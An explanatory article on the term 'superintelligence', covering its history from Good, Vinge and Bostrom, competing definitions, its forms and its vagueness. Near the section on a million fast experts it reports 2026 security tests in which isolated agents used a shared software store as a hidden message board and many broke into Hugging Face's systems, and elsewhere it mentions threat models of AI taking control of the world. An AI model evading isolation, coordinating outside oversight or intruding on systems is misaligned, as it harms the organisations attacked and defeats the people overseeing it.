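# Superintelligence as a term for AI far smarter than humans and for a high ceiling on AI progress

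## Where the word comes from

Superintelligence is the usual word for artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human beings across almost all kinds of mental work. Some writers call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, when it went by other names. Authors still disagree about which humans an AI must surpass to qualify, and by how much. Many people use the word without any threshold in mind, to mean that AI progress need not stop near the level of a clever person and could continue far beyond it.

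### Narrow AI, general AI and human level

Machines have long beaten people at particular tasks. A pocket calculator does long division faster than anyone alive, but nobody calls it superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. A chess program can beat a grandmaster but cannot book a taxi or work out why someone is upset. Researchers call such systems narrow AI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, give medical diagnosis and image recognition as further examples, and note that narrow systems often outperform people in their own field but lack versatility.

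General AI can switch between kinds of mental work, including work that nobody built it for, roughly as a person can. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the common name for AI that is about as able as a person across most mental tasks, and "human-level AI" means much the same.

The phrase "a person" is ambiguous. Some authors mean a typical adult and others mean an expert in each field. The gap is large, since a typical adult cannot read a brain scan or draft a merger agreement. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define AGI as AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. This is a fairly demanding definition, because it includes both of those tasks, which some humans can do. They also complain that authors often use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. The terms are worth keeping apart because AGI is AI at around human level, however one defines that level, and superintelligence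 is AI well above it.

### The ceiling, the date and the results

A capability ceiling is the highest level of ability that anyone or anything could reach, in one field or overall. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a low ceiling. A careful child can learn in an afternoon never to lose, and after that even the best player can only draw with her. The ceiling matters for AI because it limits how far AI can surpass people. If human experts in medicine or engineering are already close to the best possible performance, AI can do little better than match them. "Superintelligence" is a name for AI that has far surpassed human experts, which is possible only if the ceiling is well above their level.

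That is a claim about how capable AI could become. Arguments about superintelligence are often about other questions, such as how soon it will arrive or what it would achieve. The British statistician I. J. Good discussed all of these in a few pages more than sixty years ago.

When Good wrote *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. He expected them to do far more, but allowed that they might end up "merely fantastically useful". In that case they would search stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. Good called this limit a "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines, and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

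In an endnote, Good considered one reason to think otherwise. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can when it grows too large, and this might explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good found more mundane explanations more acceptable. Neurons may already be about as small as they can get without too much noise in the signals between them, and a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy. The limit on head size, at least, does not apply to computers.

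Good also gave a date for all this, 1978. He was wrong by decades, which is a reason to distrust his sense of timing but is almost no evidence of how high the ceiling is. The missed date would be evidence about the ceiling only if progress had stalled for a reason that looked permanent. Likewise, confidence that AI could go far beyond human level is not a reason to expect it soon.

In a note at the end, an editor of the volume suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway on them. The editor's example was psychical research, the study of telepathy and the like, in which many of the best scientists had worked for decades without decisive progress. It is an odd example, since there may be nothing to find, but it shows rather well that being cleverer will not help much if there is no answer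 or the evidence is out of reach.

How fast AI improves matters for policy, separately from how high its ceiling is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that people would have to prepare very differently for AI systems that could become strong enough to take control of the world before any human could react than for ones that developed the same abilities gradually. Two people who agree about the ceiling can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about the speed.

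### From Good to Bostrom

The word *superintelligence* is older than computers; Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to around 1822. People began to worry about machines smarter than humans later, at first without using the word. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people could keep the machine subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should as a species feel "greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of artificial superintelligence to this warning and to I. J. Good.

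Turing had no special name for such a machine. Good needed one because he had an argument about what it would do. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints a 1959 passage in which Good had already made the core of this argument, that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. A few years later he called it an "ultraintelligent machine". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and defines it by its ability to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

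Good used this definition as a premise in an argument. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than people can. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because it follows only if machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

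The paper is also more about how to build an ultraintelligent machine, and less about the explosion, than its reputation suggests. Good thought that anyone designing such a machine would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he set out a theory of how groups of neurons might store meanings and memories.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the idea differently. He thought that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) attributed this wall to the arrival of minds greater than human ones. He argued that once such minds drive progress, people's existing models of the world stop working. He called this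 point the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that without superhuman minds there would be no Singularity, only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Vinge mostly wrote of "superhuman" intelligence and used "superintelligence" in passing. He described several ways it might arise besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, and biologists might improve the human brain directly.

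Vinge also drew a distinction, which later authors kept, between a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is human-like but runs very fast, and a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in some way that speed alone would not produce. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce one human insight. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. If he was wrong and superhuman intelligence never emerged, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

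The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its present meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He wanted to estimate when a superintelligence might exist, so he first defined one as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science.

Bostrom started by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits, which multiplies out to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per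 second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and sixteen short of the higher one. With speeds doubling every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

All of that concerns human-level AI. Bostrom thought the further step to superintelligence would be short. AIs would help build better AIs, and a skill one AI had learned could be copied directly into another without repeating the training, which people cannot do. Even if nobody improved the software, faster chips would make the same AI think faster. After a few more doublings in speed, it would be what Vinge had called weakly superhuman and Bostrom called "weak superintelligence".

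In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, had passed Moravec's figure on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The hardware required by the lower estimate existed, but nobody knew how to write the software. Bostrom had always treated software as a separate requirement. His "wild guess" had been that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that he had outlined the case for an early date without meaning to deny that there was a case against it.

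In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom used the word mainly to make an argument about danger. He defined it slightly differently than before, as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The book describes how people might create such an intellect, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and examines strategies for avoiding it. The arrival date matters much less here than it did in 1998, and a reader can accept the whole argument whether they expect superintelligence in ten years or a hundred. But the argument does depend on a high ceiling, meaning that AI can eventually get far beyond human ability.

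The book spread the word well beyond philosophy, and others have since used it in different ways. As of late 2026, Microsoft and other companies use it to name a research goal, and Meta uses "personal superintelligence" as a slogan. In US federal usage it now means AI in general, because President Donald Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the change left the legal definition of the technology as it was.

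## What the definitions compare

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence compares a machine with "the best human brains", while his 2014 definition compares it with "humans", which could mean experts or anyone. The choice of comparison group can determine whether a given system counts as superintelligent.

Every definition has a comparison class (the humans the AI must beat), a margin (how far it must beat them), and a breadth (the range of tasks on which it must do so). Some also include a time allowance for the people or the AI. Definitions are often vague about one of these. Two readers can then agree about everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they interpret the vague part differently.

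### Individuals, organisations and all of humanity

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses separate words for AI that beats individuals and AI that also beats groups. "Superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual people at solving problems and working out what is true. It may be only slightly better, and the best people may still beat it at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these definitions are rough, and their book mostly uses the two words interchangeably. They need the distinction for a story in which AIs that start out superhuman but not superintelligent take over the world.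 They think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

Groups are much harder to beat than individuals. Boeing can design and build an airliner, which no single person could do. Bostrom said in 1998 that companies are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Excluding companies does not mean that an AI must outperform them to count as a superintelligence.

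*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines an AI as superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Each group consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The AI must reliably do better than this group in about a tenth of the time or less, which means within about a year.

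The group is hypothetical and more capable than most real ones. It can recruit from the entire human population and performs as well as such a group possibly could. If a task suits one brilliant person better than a committee, the group can assign it to that person. Genewein and colleagues chose such a demanding standard partly to avoid deciding whether an AI running as millions of copies is one individual or many. They define AGI as only about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, so there is a wide range of ability between AGI and superintelligence.

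Another approach rates an AI by how many people it can outperform and how much time those people get. A one-hour AGI beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour for each, such as sitting an exam or writing a short article. A one-month AGI beats them at month-long work, such as supervising a large project. Superintelligence, on this scale, is AI that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. Nobody has ever coordinated eight billion people for a year, so the difficulty of meeting this standard depends heavily on how well one assumes they would work together.

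Bostrom sets a similar threshold in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, he marks a level at which AI is as capable as all of human civilisation, and a higher one that he calls "strong superintelligence".

### Teams of specialists

Another 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), gives a mathematical reason for comparing AI with teams. Shane Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which defines superintelligence differently. *Organizing Intelligence* presents an economic model of firms that can employ people, AI or both. The model describes each worker by a list of scores. In a simple example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse.

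A firm that sells software with a manual needs both coding and writing, and weakness in either holds it back. Imas and colleagues therefore measure competence by the harmonic mean, which for average scores *a* and *b* is 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*) and stays close to the lower of the two. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the reverse scores. If they work together, their average scores are 5 and 5, and their competence rises to 5, although neither has improved at either skill. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining specialists "mosaic intelligence".

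Suppose an AI scores 3 for coding and 3 for writing. Its competence is 3, so it beats the coder and the writer individually but loses to the two of them together. Anyone who tested it only against individuals would wrongly think it had overtaken people.

On a chart with coding along one axis and writing along the other, the coder and the writer are two points, and every point on the straight line between them is the average of some team. The midpoint is the average of a team with equal numbers of each, and the average of a team with more coders lies nearer the coder. With a third kind of worker, the possible averages fill a triangle. With many kinds, they fill the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every worker's point.

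In this paper, an AI is superintelligent if it "dominates the convex hull of human capabilities". It has to be at least as good as every point in the shape on every ability, which here means scoring 9 or more for both coding and writing. An AI that scored 6 for both would beat any team of coders and writers of the same size at making software with a manual, but it would not be superintelligent, because the coder would still be better at coding.

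An average is never higher than its highest member, so an AI that matches the best person at each ability also matches or beats every possible team average. The test therefore compares the AI with the best person at each ability, including coordination, the ability to work well with others, which the model scores separately from skills such as coding. The hull, the set of all team averages, explains why the test should be so hard, though it doesn't make the test any harder. People pool their strengths, so an AI that is better overall than each person can still do worse than a team.

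### How far ahead

Most authors would not call an AI superintelligent if it were only slightly better than the best people at everything. They want a bigger margin, which they mostly describe with adverbs such as "much", "greatly" or "vastly". A few have tried to define the margin more exactly.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for systems far beyond that. He suggested that AI++ should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This gap is hard to measure because nobody has a scale that covers both mice and humans. Chalmers assumed for the sake of argument that a single measure of intelligence exists, and acknowledged that someone might deny it.

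He also assumed that speed and intelligence are separate, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster is not more intelligent in his sense. Other authors disagree, and this changes which systems count as superintelligent.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from the AI Futures Project, measures the margin in gaps between people, at least for AI research. It describes a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that matches the best human in the field, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies at once. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and a median researcher at a leading AI company. If the median researcher is at 0 and the best is at 1, the superintelligent one is at 3. This is much easier to picture than the mouse comparison, since people who work in a laboratory have a fair idea of how much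 better its best researcher is than an ordinary one. But it still requires a scale that measures the size of these gaps, which a ranking doesn't provide.

For superintelligence in general, the group again used adverbs to describe how far AI must surpass humans. The *Takeoff Forecast* requires an AI to be vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) required it to be "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The later definition is easier to satisfy, mainly because a system can fall short on one task and still qualify.

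Another approach is to grade an AI separately in each field. The lowest grade is subhuman, followed by par-human, which means about as good as most people. A weakly superhuman AI beats most people all of the time and everyone most of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. The top grade is optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive field. The definition includes optimal performance because no AI could beat everyone by a significant margin at games like noughts and crosses, which even a careful child can play perfectly.

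| Definition | Humans to beat | Margin | Breadth | Time allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field | None |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | As large as from a mouse to that human | Intelligence as a whole | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, unspecified | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
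| Subhuman-to-optimal scale | Everyone | Significant, or perfect performance | All cognitive fields | None |
| People-and-time scale | Eight billion people together | Any | Most cognitive tasks | One year for the people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Individuals and real groups | People cannot compete | Every practically important domain | None |
| AI Futures Project, late 2025 | The best humans | "Much better" | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
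| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Reliably better | Virtually all tasks | Ten years for the people, about one at most for the AI |
| Imas and colleagues | The best person at each ability, and so every team average | At least as good | Every ability in the model, including coordination | None |

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts than a human mind does.

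The outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. To this mind, the cup takes several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At a million times human speed, a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

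According to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom's definition requires a system to do only what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Vinge's doubts about the fast dog apply here, because although anyone can solve some problems with enough time, a typical person might fail to solve others even in a thousand years.

A quality superintelligence is suited to the second kind of problem. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explained the idea by comparing people with other animals. Thinking faster would not enable a chimpanzee to do algebra, and a thousand chimpanzees would not do any better.

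A collective superintelligence does best on work that divides into parts. Its designers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Adding members does not have the same effect as increasing speed. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The post suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the work or spend time communicating. A possible exception is that a group brings different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

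Bostrom thought that each form would be good at different things at first, but that any of them could eventually create the others. A sufficiently fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to work out how to build a better one. Which form comes first may therefore not matter much in the long run, but the differences between forms still matter to someone judging whether a particular system is superintelligent today.

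### People with better tools

People also get better at tasks, mainly through better tools and textbooks. Genewein and colleagues point out that any bar based on human performance therefore rises over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. To rule this out, they give their experts only the technology of 2010, because a group starting from there would not build a superintelligence within its ten years.

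The choice of year makes a large difference to the comparison. Biologists in 2026 have tools that those in 2010 lacked, including AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI that can read papers and write code for them. An AI could beat the 2010 biologists at designing a drug and lose to the 2026 biologists, even if both groups were equally clever. Bostrom also set a date, though a less exact one, when he tied the bar for a collective superintelligence in his 2014 book to what groups could do in the early twenty-first century. He remarked that present-day humanity comes close to being superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

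A fixed date is the right choice for measuring AI progress because the standard stays the same. It is less useful for judging whether people can still compete with AI. A law firm in 2035 will want to know whether its own lawyers, with the software they have by then, still add anything, rather than whether an AI could have beaten the lawyers of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues considered calling an AI superintelligent if it performed virtually the same on its own as it did together with a large group of people, because the people would have nothing left to contribute. They called this "human obsolescence" and decided against it. They thought it might set the bar much higher, since people who use AI could keep adding something for a long time. They also thought it misleading, because even if people could add no further thinking, they would still be needed to get what people find useful from the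 AI.

### Uneven abilities

AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Teams of AI agents, meanwhile, still had trouble keeping track of one another's work. Researchers call this uneven ability jagged. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that reaches median human level on most tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. For years, an AI may therefore be far above human level at most things and still below it at a few.

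Phrases like "virtually all tasks" are hard to apply. Suppose an AI beats the best experts at 97 tasks on a list of 100. Few people would care if the other three were writing limericks, judging wine by its description and solving cryptic crosswords, but if they were noticing its own mistakes, learning from experience and working with others, the AI could not run a small business without help. The score also depends on how the list's author divides up the tasks. Medicine could be one task or five hundred, and an AI that is good at medicine will score much better on the longer list.

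Replacing "virtually all" with "all" does not help much, since an AI that was bad only at writing limericks would then not qualify. Bostrom's "domains of interest" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "practically important" are sensible attempts to exclude such skills, but someone still has to decide what is important.

Combining the scores into one number involves the same kind of decision. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores systems between 0 and 1 on ten abilities, including planning, memory and coordination, and combines the scores with a geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. With equal weights, this means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. A system that scores 1 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.91 but a geometric mean of 0.79. Its harmonic mean, the kind of average that Imas and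 colleagues use in their example of coders and writers, is 0.53.

The system is the same in each case. Of the three averages, the harmonic mean best suits work in which one failure ruins everything, such as landing an aircraft, while the ordinary average suits work in which a strength can make up for a weakness. Someone who says AI has surpassed people "overall" is relying on one of these averages, usually without realizing it.

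### A million fast experts

The definitions differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a company builds an AI that is exactly as good as the best living expert in every field. It thinks 50 times as fast as a person, and the company can run a million copies of it.

If the group in Genewein and colleagues' definition is 30,000 experts, it does 300,000 expert-years of work in ten years. The million copies do 50 million expert-years of work in one year, so if the work divides perfectly, they finish in 0.006 of a year, or about two days. If the whole project is instead a chain of steps that each depend on the last, the work can't be divided, so extra copies don't help and only the speed does. The project then takes a fiftieth of ten years, or about 73 days. Both figures are well within the one-year limit.

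All this assumes that the copies can work together, though they need not do it perfectly. The company could switch off 970,000 of them and organise the rest like the human group, with one copy in each expert's place. If they cooperated as well as the humans, they would finish any project of pure thought in 73 days, however its parts depended on each other. Even if poor coordination made them five times slower, they would still finish in a year.

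Poor coordination could make teams of AI agents fail altogether, as they often do today. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which such teams failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, sometimes because information was lost when one agent handed work to another. In other tests from that year, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

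Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software and used it as a message board to exchange about 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of simply doing their assigned tasks.

Unlike those agents, the invented ones are as good as the best human experts in every field. If running a large organisation counts as a field, each copy is as good at it as the best manager alive. One copy can also pass another its complete working notes without losing any information, which human colleagues cannot do. But because the copies are identical, a million copies of one expert might all overlook the same thing. Imas and colleagues mention research in which varied teams outperformed teams of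 the ablest individuals, because the ablest individuals tended to have the same blind spots.

In the economic model's worked example, output per worker is highest in a team of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members, where *c* is the team's average coordination score. An ordinary worker scores 0.75, which makes the best team size six. The best human coordinator scores 0.97, and a team made up entirely of such people would work best with about 57 members. For a million copies to be the best size, *c* would have to be about 0.999998. Teams larger than the best size still produce more in total, but with diminishing returns. A single organisation of a million copies that coordinated like ordinary workers would get about a fifteenth as much from each copy as a team of six would. Two days of work would then take roughly a month, which is still inside the limit. The formula is only an illustration, and its inventors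 call it a little "ad hoc", but it suggests that outright failure to coordinate would disqualify the system and ordinary inefficiency would not.

Waiting could also disqualify it. The copies think 50 times faster, but cells in a dish still grow at their usual rate. If the ten-year project includes a year or more of waiting that nobody can shorten, the copies will miss the one-year limit, however well they cooperate. If the thinking also has to be done one step at a time, about ten months of waiting is enough to miss the limit.

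If the copies can cooperate and the work is mostly thinking, the system meets Genewein and colleagues' definition because of its speed and the number of copies. They say that a system that matches experts across a broad set of tasks, but does not exceed them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between AGI and ASI. One copy running at human speed would belong in that category.

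The system also meets Bostrom's 2014 definition, even if its copies do not coordinate, because one copy running 50 times faster than a person is a speed superintelligence. If the million copies can work together, they are also a collective superintelligence. They are not a quality superintelligence, because a human expert could have had any of their thoughts.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definitions, the system is superhuman because no individual could match it across many fields. Whether it is also superintelligent depends on whether a real organisation could compete with it, which depends almost entirely on how well its copies coordinate. If they work well together, few organisations could compete, except perhaps where the work is mostly waiting or building things. If they get in one another's way, a good company might beat them at a large project.

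The system falls short of several other definitions. Bostrom's 1998 wording requires a mind much smarter than the best human brains, and this one only equals them, although he did use "weak superintelligence" for human-level AI running on faster hardware. Chalmers would not count the speed. The system may well qualify as his AI+, since no human is the best at everything, but his standard for superintelligence is an AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and the system is nowhere near that. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" describes the system almost exactly, but for only one field, and the project defines superintelligence as far more capable than that. On the scale that runs from subhuman to optimal, the system would need to beat the best people by a significant margin, but it only matches them.

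If all eight billion people counted as experts, humanity would do 8 billion expert-years of work in its year, and the system would need 160 years to match that. The system would really need far less time, because most people are not experts in any given problem and could not usefully join in. The definition also sets no deadline for the AI, so even 160 years might be allowed.

The system is superintelligent under the general definition in *Organizing Intelligence*, since matching the best person at every ability is enough to dominate the hull. In the paper's worked example, however, a superintelligence must exceed every human at tasks and at coordination, and must coordinate so well that output per copy keeps rising however large the firm becomes. A system that only matches the best people doesn't meet this second standard unless its speed counts as extra competence, and even then it would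 need to coordinate better than any human.

Some authors have a different name for such a system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a 2023 scale from Google DeepMind whose top level, "Superhuman", is for AI that outperforms all skilled humans. The invented system would just miss that level, because it equals the best of them but doesn't outperform them. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "full AGI" for AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and keeps "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. It describes full AGI as the kind of intelligence a large collection of top experts would have if they could be combined.

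## How the word points in a direction without setting a threshold

A million fast copies of the best experts would be superintelligent by some definitions and not by others. Many people who use the word never settle such cases, and much of what they want to say doesn't require it. They take human ability as a starting point and say that AI could go far beyond it, without specifying how far. The phrase "well north of London" is similar. People can disagree about whether it applies to Leeds while agreeing that it applies to Shetland, and they don't need to settle the question about Leeds to say that summer nights are shorter well north of London.

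Other people use "superintelligence" for a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed, so they have to say where the threshold is. The same speaker often uses the word for both a direction and a threshold. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports a speech that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave in New Delhi in February 2026. Altman said that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive could. This treats superintelligence as a range of capability, with the ability to do the chief executive's job somewhere within it. He also said that OpenAI might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence". That forecast needs a threshold because it gives a date, but he didn't specify one. His adjectives make the threshold harder to guess, because "early"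 suggests a lower one and "true" suggests a higher one.

### How a vague word can be informative

Philosophers use "vague" more narrowly than most people do, for words with borderline cases that no investigation could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again won't help, because the uncertainty is about the word. Choosing a comparison group doesn't remove it either, because "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" also has borderline cases. Similarly, someone who says that a superintelligence must be much better than the best human expert has chosen a comparison group, but "much" still has borderline cases.

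"Superintelligence" is ambiguous as well as vague. It can mean AI that outperforms individuals or AI that outperforms whole organisations, and a speaker can remove that ambiguity in one sentence by saying which she means. Either meaning is still vague, and to make it precise she would have to invent a cut-off. That is fine as long as she admits that the cut-off is hers and not part of the word's ordinary meaning.

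A word with no exact threshold can still be informative. The cognitive scientist Paul Égré explains how in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026). "Taller than 173 cm" rules out every height up to 173 cm. "Tall" means something like "taller than *t*", where *t* is a threshold that nobody has fixed. Hearing that a stranger is tall doesn't strictly rule out any height, but it makes greater heights more likely.

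The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose, unrealistically, that ability is a single number. Some people call an AI superintelligent once it is 1 unit above human level, others at 3 units, and others at 6. An engineer's friend thinks a new system is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 7 units above human level. The engineer then tells her that the system is superintelligent. She doesn't know which threshold the engineer uses and thinks the three equally likely.

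A system at 0 passes none of the three bars, so the engineer would not have called it superintelligent. A system at 2 passes one bar, a system at 4 passes two, and a system at 7 passes all three. The chances that the engineer would make the remark are therefore 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The friend weights each possibility by these chances and scales the results so they add up to 1, which gives probabilities of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Her average estimate of the system's level rises from 3.25 units to about 5.2. It would have risen to 5.5 if the engineer had said "more than 3 units above human level", so the vague remark produces most of the increase that the precise one would have.

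Égré adds that vague words let people stay truthful when they are unsure. A researcher may be confident that AI will go far beyond human level but have no idea how far, so any number she gave would be made up.

Vague words are subject to the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Someone could similarly argue that each new AI model is only slightly better than the last, so if the last one wasn't superintelligent, the new one isn't either. Repeated often enough, this argument would lead to the absurd conclusion that no AI could ever be superintelligent. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but people can recognise ten thousand grains as a heap without resolving that disagreement.

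The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website notes that there was no exact day on which computers began to play chess at human level, but they had passed that level by the time they could crush the world champion. Superintelligence may arrive in the same way, without any release that everyone recognises as the first.

The lack of a threshold would be a serious loss if crossing one had sudden effects. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold for AGI will lead to sudden impacts, so a company's announcement that it had crossed one would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. Believers in an intelligence explosion would disagree, since they expect progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. But that ability is then the important threshold, and they can name it directly.

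### Why some authors leave the distance open

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI much smarter than humans, which means getting it to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, explains in a footnote that they wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". They were very unsure how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so they aimed for the harder target.

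This is a sensible way to plan when the speed is unknown. OpenAI's methods at the time relied on people judging an AI's answers, and Leike and Sutskever expected those methods to fail once the AI was much smarter than its judges. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on a lot of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. For this plan, they needed to know the direction of AI progress and that it might not stop for long at human level, but not how far it would go.

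They also wrote that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". That prediction needs a threshold, and they gave none. They were more careful about their own goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. In another footnote, they said that a solution has to include evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers. The test is loose, but outsiders could at least see whether the team had passed it.

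Genewein and colleagues defend coarse definitions using the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, weighted toward simpler tasks. The score varies continuously, so they see no need to fix the exact values at which AGI and superintelligence begin. They need only a significant gap between the two, because their paper is about how AI might get from one to the other.

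Nobody can calculate this score for a person or a real AI system, and Genewein and colleagues say they don't use it literally. It shows that "more intelligent" can have a consistent meaning across an enormous range of tasks, but it can't show where any system falls on the scale. They gave readers a more concrete picture with their tens of thousands of experts.

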